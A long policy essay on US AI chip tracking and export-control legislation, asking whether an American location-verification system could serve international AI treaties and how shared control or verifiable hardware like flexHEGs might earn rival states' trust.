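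American critics also doubt that Nvidia can police its own customers. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Steve Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The main case at issue was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire calls this a massive compliance failure and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. If Congress agrees, it will probably give Commerce more control over the system, which would make Americans more likely to trust it but wouldn't reassure other states.

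### Whether it would work, and at what cost

The chip industry has been inconsistent about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's own representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, but Nvidia later made location checks a condition for foreign customers, which it would hardly have done if it thought them infeasible.

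The best evidence on whether these methods are effective, and not just feasible, is the September study from CSET. It compared physical inspections, inspections by video, inspections by post, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Emily Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four of the study's criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. This is a problem for the company attestations that the act allows, since a signed statement is only as reliable as the inspection or inventory behind it.

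The study then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than timed replies did. The study therefore recommends timed replies as the main method, with inspectors following up on suspicious results.

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The 2024 IAPS study was more optimistic, estimating that a software-only timing scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The two assessments are not directly comparable, because CSET's recommended system also includes physical inspections. Even many times the IAPS estimate would be small compared with the value of the chips, since a single large data centre can hold billions of dollars' worth.

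CSET is more doubtful about the benefits. Location checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, so even a modest effect could be worthwhile. But Voltgrid News reports that, according to CSET, timing can locate a chip only to within about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Timing also cannot show who is using a chip, and a well-funded adversary could fake its location.

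Because a treaty verifier needs clear evidence and not just leads, the same system would have to include many more inspections.

The study recommends letting companies try out different methods first, after which BIS could choose among them. A single body would then be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would stop Nvidia from judging its own customers, but BIS would choose the operator and could presumably replace it, so a Chinese or Indian official would still see an American system.

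### How the design compares with a treaty verifier

Some gaps between the act and a treaty verifier are easier to close because closing them would not make smugglers harder to catch. For example, Congress could let Malaysian auditors attest, or have several governments choose the landmark operator. Covering chips inside the United States might even help catch smugglers. McGuire points out that US rules do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese companies operating in the United States. One such company, Aivres, may have supplied Megaspeed.

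Other changes would defeat the purpose of the law. The United States would not give China a vote on whether China is a destination of concern. BIS would not want to show Chinese officials the full record, because they could see from it which missing chips American investigators had noticed, but it could show each host country the entries for its own territory. The United States would also find it hard to give up the waiver, because Congress wants the system to preserve American technological leadership as well as catch smugglers.

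For each part of the system, the table shows whether Congress could meet the demand and still have a working export control ("amendment"), or whether meeting it would defeat the law's purpose ("conflict").

| Part of the system | Who would control it | What a treaty verifier needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Commerce Secretary, after consulting other US departments and the public | Consent of all parties | Conflict |
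| Naming destinations of concern | US arms-embargo list, plus the Secretary's additions | No discrimination between parties | Conflict |
| Varying the requirements by region and party | Commerce Secretary | Common rules for all parties | Amendment |
| Deciding which chips to cover | Congress and the Secretary | All relevant chips | Amendment for chips in the United States; Chinese-made chips in China would need China's consent |
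| Attesting that chips are in place | US companies and others the Secretary finds reliable | Equal right to take part | Amendment |
| Running the landmark servers | Not specified | Control shared among the parties | Amendment |
| Keeping the record of locations and users | Commerce Secretary | Access to the evidence for all parties | Conflict, though host countries could see their own entries |
| Acting on a failed check | BIS | Clear and convincing evidence before any finding | Amendment |
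| Contesting a finding | Commerce, with limited review by US courts | A procedure open to the accused state | Amendment |
| Waiving the requirements | Commerce Secretary, with 30 days' notice to Congress | No party able to stop the checks alone | Conflict |
| Protecting confidential data | Commerce Secretary | Protection of security and commercial secrets | Met against outsiders, but not against the US government |
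| Reviewing how well the system works | Commerce Secretary, in repeated assessments | Periodic review | Met |

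## The view that rules made under threat will be seen as American instruments

Congress could make every amendment in that table and, on one view, other states would still be unwise to trust the result. What matters on this view is why the United States wrote the rules and how it got its allies to adopt them. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The United States wrote its chip rules to keep chips from named rivals, above all China.
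2. Allies adopted the rules to avoid penalties, so their agreement says little about whether the rules are fair.
3. The rivals had no say.
4. A state that has used its control of a supply chain against a rival once can do so again.
5. A rival should therefore discount whatever the system reports.

The rules clearly target China, since the House draft of the MATCH Act names Huawei and SMIC. The claim about allies is weaker because the Dutch and Japanese controls were partly a compromise. For AI chips, that claim is still a prediction.

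### What consent under pressure is worth

The idea that consent given under pressure counts for little has a basis in political philosophy. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that states' consent gives a body such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) the right to make rules only if that consent is substantially voluntary. They doubt that a weak democracy's membership of the WTO qualifies, because staying out would harm it so much. A Dutch government that adopts an American control to stop American officials from licensing ASML's exports is in a similar position, since its agreement mainly shows that it wanted to avoid the consequences of refusing.

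Their own standard therefore requires more than the continuing consent of democratic states. An institution must not persistently violate basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and roughly follow its declared procedures and goals. It must also give outsiders the information they need to judge it, and let them challenge the terms on which its officials are held accountable.

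The demand for information applies most directly to chips. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders who cannot get information to someone buying a used car whose seller won't let a mechanic look at it. The buyer reasonably assumes that the car is bad, even without finding a fault. A Chinese official who cannot see the Commerce Department's record of chip locations is in much the same position. Regular reports to Congress would not help, because they would make the department accountable only to Americans. Buchanan and Keohane make the same complaint about the World Bank, which has long been accountable mainly to its biggest donors.

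However, their standard supports the argument less than it seems to. They do not call the WTO illegitimate merely because states lose a lot by staying out. Under their standard, an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger with each criterion it meets, and a flawed institution may still deserve support if the alternatives are worse. So a chip rule that allies adopted under threat could still become legitimate later if its administrators opened their records, or if it were the only workable system available.

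Buchanan and Keohane also hold that undemocratic governments that abuse human rights cannot make an institution legitimate by consenting to it. They argue that requiring every state's consent would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". On this test, objections from India and Brazil would count, but China's might not. An AI treaty would still need China's signature, even if the test is philosophically right.

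### Rules that single out a target

In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), the American international lawyer Thomas Franck called it surprising that states mostly obey international rules that hardly anyone can force on them. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, he argues that a rule pulls states towards compliance when they believe that its makers and enforcers followed "right process". He looks for four signs of this: a clear meaning, visible marks of authority, consistent treatment of similar cases, and a link to accepted procedures for making rules.

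American chip rules are weakest at treating like cases alike. The bill of attainder, a law directed at a single case, ranks lowest on Franck's scale, and the US Constitution prohibits it. A rule that names particular Chinese companies comes close to being one.

Franck accepts that rules can treat states differently. World trade rules generally forbid favouring one trading partner over another, but let rich countries offer better terms to poor ones. He considers this exception coherent because it follows a general principle and serves the purpose of the rules. A chip rule could similarly require closer checks in any country where inspectors had found large-scale smuggling. China might well be one of those countries, but it would know why it faced closer checks and how to end them.

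The chip rules have a mixed record on Franck's other signs. A fixed limit in milliseconds is clear, but the Commerce Secretary's open-ended power to add destinations of concern is not. Another sign is marks of authority. Franck points out that lightly armed UN peacekeepers restrain much stronger forces, partly because their blue helmets represent the international community. A landmark server run by the US Commerce Department would have no such standing in Beijing, even if it ran the same software as a UN server, because its authority would come from an American statute and not from a procedure that China had accepted.

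But Franck is explaining why states obey rules, whereas a verifier needs states to believe its findings. China could reject the authority behind a location check and still accept the measurement, just as a driver who thinks a speed limit is unjust can trust the speedometer. Franck also observes that states feel strong pressure to follow unjust rules if the rules are old. States might therefore come to accept a coerced rule over several decades, but that would do little to help those who want an AI treaty soon.

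### Control of the hub

The fear that the United States would misuse its position again has a stronger historical basis. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, study how states use commercial networks to coerce others. Such networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub and suitable domestic institutions can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

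One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks set it up as a cooperative in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a system that a New York bank was developing. They put its headquarters near Brussels to keep it out of the rivalry between New York and London. In 1992 SWIFT refused to give its data to an international body that fights money laundering. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury compelled it to hand over records. SWIFT kept a copy of them in Virginia, which made this easier. Both sides kept the arrangement secret.

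In 2012 the European Union forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. The EU was under American pressure, but it was also concerned about Iran's nuclear programme. In 2018 the United States wanted the banks cut off again. The EU did not, but SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions under the threat of US sanctions.

A system for tracking AI chips would offer similar opportunities. The Commerce Department could use the system's record to monitor computing power in other countries, and the United States could withhold new chips or software updates from a country it wanted to punish. The Chip Security Act would also give American officials the legal powers that Farrell and Newman consider necessary. Chinese officials could also cite cases of espionage involving Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA secretly co-owned, and UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq.

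Farrell and Newman do not claim that a state exploits every hub it controls. The United States collected enormous amounts of internet data but largely avoided cutting countries off, partly because it lacked the legal tools and partly because it saw an open internet as good for American interests. In the SWIFT case, American officials read genuine messages and excluded real banks, and Farrell and Newman describe no forged records. Their work gives a Chinese official strong reasons to worry about what the United States would learn from a verification system it ran, but much weaker reasons to think it would falsify the results.

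Even a modest suspicion that the operator might lie would weaken the system's evidence, though. Suppose an Indian official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China is breaking a treaty. If the operator is honest, the system flags 90 per cent of violators and, by mistake, 5 per cent of states that comply, so a flag on China should raise the official's estimate to 67 per cent. If the official also sees a 20 per cent chance that the operator would accuse China whatever the facts, the same flag should raise the estimate only to about 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a fairly small doubt about the operator could ruin a system that has to produce clear and convincing evidence.

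The same calculation shows that the argument's conclusion is too broad, because a rival should discount only the reports that serve the operator's interests. If the only suspicion is that the operator makes false accusations against China, a report clearing China keeps its full value. A report that an American company had moved undeclared chips would be especially believable from an American operator.

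### Who argues this way about chips

Chinese commentators concentrate on sovereignty. In the Global Times article *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (Ma, 2026), Zhou Mi, who works at a research academy under China's commerce ministry, objects to US demands that allies supply information and rewrite their rules. He says "Washington is effectively seeking to dictate how sovereign nations regulate business activities". Jian Junbo of Fudan University describes the MATCH Act as a pursuit of technological hegemony that harms Europe too. The commerce ministry warned in April that the act would seriously disrupt the international trading order.

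All three were talking about chipmaking equipment, and none argued that an American location report would be false. They also have obvious reasons to complain. China wants to keep buying and repairing Dutch machines, and it benefits if Europeans see American policy as an attack on them.

In the United States, the warning comes from people who want American chips to sell, or to be secure. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, writes in DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a tracking mandate would create "the impression of deepening U.S. government control". He expects Chinese companies would market their own products as "tracking-free". Flynn calls allies' existing worries about American technology unfounded, so he is predicting a suspicion he does not share. The council's members would have to comply with the mandate, and he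 would prefer that Congress give BIS more staff.

CSIS, which is concerned with keeping America's lead in AI, fears that buyers would come to see American chips as "tools of extraterritorial regulation rather than neutral infrastructure". It also expects Beijing to portray even limited tracking as overreach. As a parallel, it cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter partly because its software might give the United States control over the aircraft.

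The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries more about hackers, who might use a tracking mechanism to find chips or disable them. It cites the precedent of the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen in. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it a year later, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

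These American warnings are predictions about foreign buyers, made by people with other reasons to oppose or doubt the mandate, so they are weak evidence of what foreign governments think. Chinese regulators' decision to summon Nvidia in 2025 over alleged back doors is better evidence. But one of Flynn's complaints matters a good deal for a treaty. He objects that a version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification", meaning checks on the tasks that chips are running. This would be the most useful feature of an American system for a treaty limiting training runs, which would need that kind of information, but it would also arouse the most suspicion.

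### A separate system for the treaty

If the argument is right, a treaty should use a system that all the parties negotiate from the start, separate from the export-control system. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay, comes close to this position, though it doesn't discuss chip verification. It argues that US controls on China have blocked an international regime for AI safety. It recommends direct talks between the two countries on advanced AI, fewer controls on some hardware to build confidence, and a wider forum that includes India, Singapore and others.

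A separate system would have its own servers, records, inspectors and procedure for disputes, while American export checks continued. A group of governments could easily afford the extra servers. CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

The chips are much harder to separate. If Nvidia supplies the software and the keys with which its chips sign their replies, a treaty body could own every server and still depend on an American company for every signature. To remove that dependence, the parties would have to inspect how Nvidia creates and stores the keys, or attach their own verification hardware. Either would take time and need Nvidia's cooperation. Meanwhile, the United States would still have an export-control record that the other parties lacked.

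### Coerced, or aimed at a rival?

The argument combines two complaints, that the United States forced its rules on allies and that it aimed them at China. A rule could be open to one complaint and not the other. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea could willingly adopt location checks that apply only to chips that might reach China. Or Washington could use threats to make the same three countries accept checks on every large data centre, including those in Virginia, with Chinese inspectors getting the same access as American ones. Beijing would surely prefer the second rule, even though it was adopted under threat.

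SWIFT's founding banks joined freely, but SWIFT still disconnected Iranian banks in 2012. Franck's objection to laws that single out a target also applies however willingly legislators voted for them. So the argument shows that a rival has good reason to distrust a system that its adversary controls and has aimed at it, but not that coercion makes a rule untrustworthy.

The technology also does not have to be used against China. According to The Cairo Review, interest in restricting computing hardware began with preventing the misuse of advanced AI in general and shifted towards China around 2021 and 2022. A treaty could return to the general aim, but the Chip Security Act could not easily do so, because its main purpose is to keep chips out of China.

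China would probably trust a rule that US allies adopted freely, but against China, no more than one they adopted under US pressure, and it might trust it less. China can court a reluctant ally. Ma reports that the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers reaffirmed the importance of their dialogue on export controls the day before the Dutch trade minister told parliament that he opposed the MATCH Act. A willing coalition would give China fewer chances to do this and would look more like containment. Free adoption might matter more to officials in India or Brazil, who have less reason to see themselves as the target and may only want to know whether anyone outside Washington thinks the rule is sensible.

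Coercion does matter to Beijing in a narrower way, because agreement among several governments is stronger evidence if each of them could have disagreed. Suppose a treaty put Dutch, Japanese and American operators in charge of the landmark servers. Beijing could count them as three independent checks only if it believed that The Hague and Tokyo would contradict Washington when the data required it. An ally that rewrote its export law to avoid American penalties might also withhold a report that Washington would dislike. The MATCH Act gives Beijing grounds for that suspicion, although the Dutch campaign against the bill is some evidence that The Hague is willing to oppose Washington.

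## The view that pressure can come first and shared control later

A more hopeful view is that a rule can begin as a tool of American policy and later come under shared control. Its supporters can accept that the United States aimed its chip rules at China and pushed its allies to match them. On this view, the alternative is usually no system at all, because governments that distrust each other rarely build something this complicated together from scratch. They might find it easier to take over a working system and argue about who runs it.

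### What an imposed rule leaves behind

If the United States and China opened talks on an AI treaty next month, they would have few tested ways of checking each other's compliance. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of methods needed years of research and development before they could be used. Few governments would fund that work for a treaty that nobody has agreed to negotiate, but Congress may well fund it to catch chip smugglers.

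An export rule would also get the technology into data centres early. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year and, from some date, every new chip carries a security mechanism. After three years, capacity would be eight times as large, and at least seven-eighths of it would come from chips with the mechanism. If negotiators instead waited three years before requiring the mechanism, they would start with no chips that had it. The Chip Security Act would reach a smaller share because it covers only exports, but the head start could still be large.

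The people running the system would also learn how often compliant chips fail a location test, which IAPS could estimate only from rough trials. An agency that had collected millions of replies from real data centres would know the error rates, and negotiators need those to agree on what counts as a violation. Export controls might also simplify the talks. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating AI chips in fewer places reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

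Some of this inheritance would be hard to use, however. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that security features designed for commercial use would often not be secure enough for a treaty, because the attacker may be a government that has the chip in its own building. The staff and the error rates would probably carry over better than the keys and the software.

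### Why joining is not proof of benefit

Even if an imposed rule proved useful to later negotiators, it could still be bad for the states that accepted it. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber explained how in several papers and in his book *Ruling the World* (2000). In *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, Gruber (1999) argues that a state may join an arrangement voluntarily while fully expecting to be worse off than before, contrary to many theories of international cooperation, which assume that every state that joins voluntarily benefits. This happens when other states have "go-it-alone power", meaning that they can proceed without the reluctant state and still gain. Once they do, the reluctant state can't return to the old state of affairs and can only join or stay out. According to the bookseller Powell's summary of *Ruling the World*, the losers don't withdraw later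 because many of the winners would go on benefiting without them.

Suppose an ally's position is worth 0 under the old rules. If it joins the new arrangement, it gets −1, because its companies lose sales. If it stays out, it gets −3, because its companies lose the same sales and foreign officials now decide on their licences. The old rules are no longer an option, so the ally joins and ends up worse off than it started. An official in New Delhi who sees only the signature can tell that joining was better than staying out, but not whether the ally is better off than it was under the old rules. The Dutch decision to control the 1980i in 2024 looks a lot like this, since American officials were already licensing the machine.

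Gruber's theory does not require a threat. His example in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999) is NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. He argues that the Canadian and Mexican governments intensely disliked it but joined "without in any way being bullied or coerced". The MATCH Act is cruder, because Washington would deliberately create much of the disadvantage of staying out. But an ally would face the same kind of choice, so the absence of a threat is also weak evidence that those who join benefit. A Malaysian cloud company might accept Nvidia's tracking software without pressure from any government, only because it would do worse without Nvidia's chips.

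Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised Gruber's insight into why states join institutions but disagreed with his explanation for their growing number and strength. Even if Gruber's account explains only part of world politics, the argument about chips requires only that some arrangements start under pressure.

The strong state could improve the result by offering benefits, such as research contracts or easier access to American chips. If these were worth 1.5 to the ally, joining would be worth 0.5, more than the 0 it had before the threat. But the ally would have joined without them, so other states could still infer very little from its signature. A better test would come if Washington later withdrew the threat, so that leaving meant a return to 0. An ally that gets 0.5 would then stay, and one that gets −1 would leave.

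A vote on the rules could also help. Suppose the ally has an even chance of winning an amendment worth 2 to it, perhaps permission to keep servicing old machines. Joining is then worth −1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0 on average. A veto over whether the rule takes effect at all would do more, because the ally could again choose its old option, worth 0. Its agreement would then be evidence that it expected to benefit.

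None of this would benefit India much, so anyone who wanted to extend the allies' rule to third states would have to offer those states something too.

### Bargaining power over standards

Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) examines how states reached agreements on radio, telephones and satellites. States often wanted a common arrangement but disagreed about which one. Krasner describes this as a dispute over where to settle on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Better information or better-designed institutions cannot resolve such a dispute, and he finds that the outcome depended mainly on relative bargaining power.

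Krasner's cases give some support to the view that shared control can follow pressure. New technologies shifted power between states, and new arrangements followed, so a state that shapes the first standard does not necessarily keep control of it. But where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, no regime formed and the stronger states did as they pleased. This happened with remote sensing, the observation of the Earth from satellites. Remote sensing closely resembles chip tracking, because in both a powerful state collects information about what is inside other countries. On Krasner's account, the United States would have little reason to share a tracking system while it dominated the supply of advanced chips.

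Daniel Drezner puts more weight on market size. His book *All Politics Is Global*, which he summarizes in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2007), argues that governments with large markets write the rules others follow. In his view, agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. When they disagree, they may promote rival standards, as the United States and the European Union did for genetically modified crops, and other countries have to pick a side. At the time, Drezner counted only those two as great powers in regulation. Ann Florini replied from Singapore that China and India would have to take part "as decision-makers, not just rule-takers".

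For chips, Florini looks right at least about China, which has a huge market and makes its own chips. By pressuring the Dutch and Japanese into adopting its rules, Washington might therefore create only one of two rival standards, one with tracked Nvidia chips and the other with untracked Huawei chips.

Drezner also argues that rules become harder to change as domestic groups invest in them. An American tracking system would create such groups, including the officials, contractors and auditors who ran it. The trained staff who made a handover possible could also be among those with the most reason to oppose it.

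### Export enforcement first, treaties later

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied a version of this sequence to AI chips. It called export enforcement an "especially promising near-term application" and put international agreements among "later applications". It proposed a security module on every high-end data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working without current software and, where required, a valid licence. Early versions could go into chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough for the full design.

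CNAS saw it as an advantage that governments would not have to use the features as soon as companies installed them. Negotiators would have a mechanism ready to use, but its presence would alarm buyers. An Indian official, for example, would want to know who could activate it and for what purpose.

The report recommended that American diplomats coordinate standards with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and that the Commerce Department reward chip companies with better access to export markets. It did not propose threatening allies. For cooperation on AI agreements, it recommended working closely with "like-minded allies" such as Britain and the European Union. So CNAS set out the order of events but did not offer a plan for sharing control with China.

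CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) recommended starting with mechanisms that were ready, such as checks on which country a chip is in. It mentioned future international agreements only briefly and matched each mechanism to "U.S. policy objectives".

Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the first CNAS report, has since worked out the later stage in more detail. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. They expect US export controls and companies' wish to protect their AI models to drive early development, with international governance to follow. Depending on the arrangement, anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could set the rules. Aarne and Petrie accept that early versions may not aim to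 earn international trust, and that states would probably not accept them for long. An international body would eventually have to take over.

This plan depends on American policy remaining consistent. Petrie and colleagues cite a US framework of January 2025 that would have required extensive security measures in some foreign data centres from 2026. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, a month after the date on their report.

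Work on treaties and work on enforcement have continued side by side. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats export controls as the foundation for the agreement it proposes among chip producers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites the first CNAS report. Avellar and Grunewald focus on measures BIS could put in place within about a year. Grunewald had co-written an earlier CNAS report on chip smuggling.

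Most backers of the US bills show no sign of having a treaty in mind. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), describes the set of bills as stronger restrictions on chip sales to China. The centrepiece of the set, according to Faisal, is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Some supporters outside Congress come from groups that worry about AI catastrophes, and they may be thinking further ahead. But a handover to shared control would need the support of a later Congress, and this one has shown little interest in the idea.

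### What a handover would take

The first step in a handover would be for Congress to add treaty verification to the purposes of the Chip Security Act and stop officials from using treaty data for sanctions or new export bans. Otherwise, China's own declarations would give American export officials a list of targets. American officials would lose some useful leads, but in return they would get information about Chinese data centres that they now have to obtain by other means, including spying. If the agreement took the form of a treaty under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present would also have to approve it.

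Treaty rules would then have to replace the list of destinations of concern. A chip in Shanghai would comply if China had declared it and used it within the agreed limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a multilateral body set the technical thresholds, keep the control lists and classify buyers. The paper suggests the G7, the OECD or the UN as conveners, but of the three, China and India belong only to the UN.

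Washington would probably resist this change more than any other, since the current list exists to keep advanced chips out of countries like China. It could try to keep its sales restrictions and share only the checking. Beijing would then have to open its data centres to inspection while still unable to buy the best chips, and would surely ask for access to those chips in return. American officials might agree to sell some if they could verify how China used them.

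The same duties would also have to apply inside the United States, so data centres in Virginia would register their chips and respond to the same servers as data centres in Malaysia. American companies would complain about costs and trade secrets, and the Pentagon would want exemptions. But China could claim any exemption that the United States took, so American officials would have a reason to ask for few.

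Joint control of the servers and records would be much more useful after this, because the records would no longer leave out most of the computing power in the United States. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would still look for cheating and would probably report what they found to the body. That should make the change easier for Washington to accept, because it would keep its satellites and informants even though it would lose its exclusive view of other countries' chips.

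Authority over software updates is harder to share. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a chip might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working. Whoever signs the updates could then disable another country's chips by withholding a signature. Under joint control, several governments would have to sign each update. If all of them had to agree, any one could block an urgent repair, and if a majority were enough, that majority could force a harmful update on a rival. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring consensus or a supermajority, and letting old software run longer when governments disagree. Nvidia would strongly object to letting Chinese officials hold up its software, even just the part that answers location checks. But Washington would want a say over the software on Huawei's chips, and it could hardly expect one without giving Beijing a say over the software on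 Nvidia's.

A government accused of hiding chips would need an appeal panel with access to the raw evidence. Washington has little use for such a panel while it makes all the accusations, but it would want one as soon as American data centres could fail a check. Funding should be easier to settle, at least for the servers. The parties could split the cost by a fixed formula and pay a year or two ahead, so that no government could stop the checks by withholding its share. The United States might pay less than if it ran the whole system alone.

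Finally, the parties would have to agree on what happens when one of them leaves. The United States would probably welcome a right to withdraw, because it could then take back control if the treaty failed. China would worry about this, because the United States would keep copies of the records and its jurisdiction over Nvidia, and might soon have its old system running again. A long notice period and a guarantee that installed chips would keep working would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

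### Why Washington might share control

A promise to share control later is easy to break. Once allies have changed their laws and the chips are in place, Washington has most of what it wanted and less reason to offer anything. It could also change course more than once. Gruber (2005), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, finds that many newer international institutions are strikingly flexible, and asks whether unequal power and the risk of a change of government help explain this. One US administration could more easily open a flexible system to other countries, but the next could also more easily close it. Allies would at least have a date to bargain over if the MATCH Act passed with the five-year expiry in the House draft.

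Washington's main reason to share control is that its rivals might accept equal obligations in return. Petrie and colleagues argue that major states are reluctant to restrict their own AI development without credible assurance that competitors will do the same. A tracking system that China rejects cannot give the United States that assurance, however well it detects smuggling.

Suppose that sole control of the system is worth 2 to the US government, that verified limits on Chinese training runs are worth 5, and that accepting the same limits at home is a loss of 2. Sharing control is then worth 5 − 2 = 3, which is more than the 2 from keeping sole control. But if American officials expect to stay well ahead anyway, they might value limits on China at only 3. Sharing control would then be worth 1, and they would keep sole control.

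This second case is a real possibility. Scher and Thiergart note that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if strong export controls and cybersecurity preserve the American lead. The better those controls worked, the less reason Washington would have to share the system. Gruber argues that the states least unhappy without an institution have more influence over its design, so the United States could then insist on terms that China would refuse.

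China's bargaining position would improve as it made more of its own chips, and Washington would have more reason to want inspectors in Chinese data centres. But a system built into allied chips would cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. A handover is most plausible while China has enough of its own chips to worry Washington but still uses enough allied ones to make the existing system worth taking over. That period might be short, and by then Beijing would have spent years treating the system as a threat.

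## The view that a design anyone can check matters more than its origin

If Chinese engineers could take a verification device apart and confirm that it did only what its makers claimed, Beijing would have less reason to care that Congress had paid for it. People who hold this view accept that an American system would be suspect at first. They want evidence from the device to replace trust in its maker, so that an official in New Delhi could judge a report from Malaysia without asking how the Dutch or the Japanese came to adopt the rule behind it.

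The most detailed proposal, from Petrie and colleagues, is to add flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, to AI chips. A flexHEG consists of a sealed enclosure and a second processor. Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers would all trust any institution to inspect their AI programmes, so they want the device to do this instead.

### How a guarantee processor would work

An AI chip is too complicated for outsiders to check completely, and its designer would not want to publish its design. The second processor, called a guarantee processor, could be small and simple enough to publish without giving away Nvidia's secrets. It would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, where it could read the instructions and data passing between them.

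Suppose a treaty limits how much computation anyone may use to train a single model, and a company trains one on 50,000 chips. Each chip's guarantee processor counts the operations on that chip. The processors then exchange encrypted, signed messages to add up their counts, and produce a signed statement that the total was below the limit. An inspector can check the signature without learning the exact total or anything about the model's design. The same processors could answer timed location checks.

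The enclosure protects the secret key that the processor uses for signing. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion, for example through a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and wipes the key. It could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip. A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler and only leaves marks for an inspector to find. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have already done. A guarantee about the future, such as that a chip will not take part in a banned training run, would need an enclosure that can disable the chip. Foreign buyers might well see that as a kill switch, so the designers would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor and give nobody a way to trigger it remotely.

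Sealed security modules exist, but not for AI chips, which give off far more heat. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the main US standard for such modules, and nobody knew how well they would withstand attacks by a government laboratory. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that new AI chips with built-in flexHEGs would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in the most advanced AI development. Replacing the network card that connects the chips to the rest of the data centre would be faster, and a company other than Nvidia could make the new card.

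### Three ways to earn trust in a design

Aarne and Petrie describe three routes by which rival states might come to trust such a device. The cheapest is to start with an existing security module and have foreign experts review it while its makers explain each design choice. This addresses the suspicion that the maker left a careless flaw or hid a back door. The maker would have to open its files to a rival country's engineers, and in many commercial chips the security features are so closely integrated with the rest of the processor that other manufacturers could not copy them separately. Non-profit projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes designs for security chips, avoid much of this problem. But reviewers see only the finished design, and a well-hidden weakness can look like an ordinary engineering decision.

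Engineers from rival states could instead design the device together from scratch. Anyone who proposed an unusual number or material would have to explain why the alternatives were worse, which would make it harder to pass off a hidden weakness as an ordinary design choice. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be most necessary for the enclosure, because physical security is less mature than cryptography and engineers cannot prove mathematically that an enclosure works. Joint design would probably take years, and each side would learn something about how the other protects its hardware. American export law might forbid some of the exchange. If India did not take part, it would still have to review the finished design, but it would know that two rivals had argued over the details.

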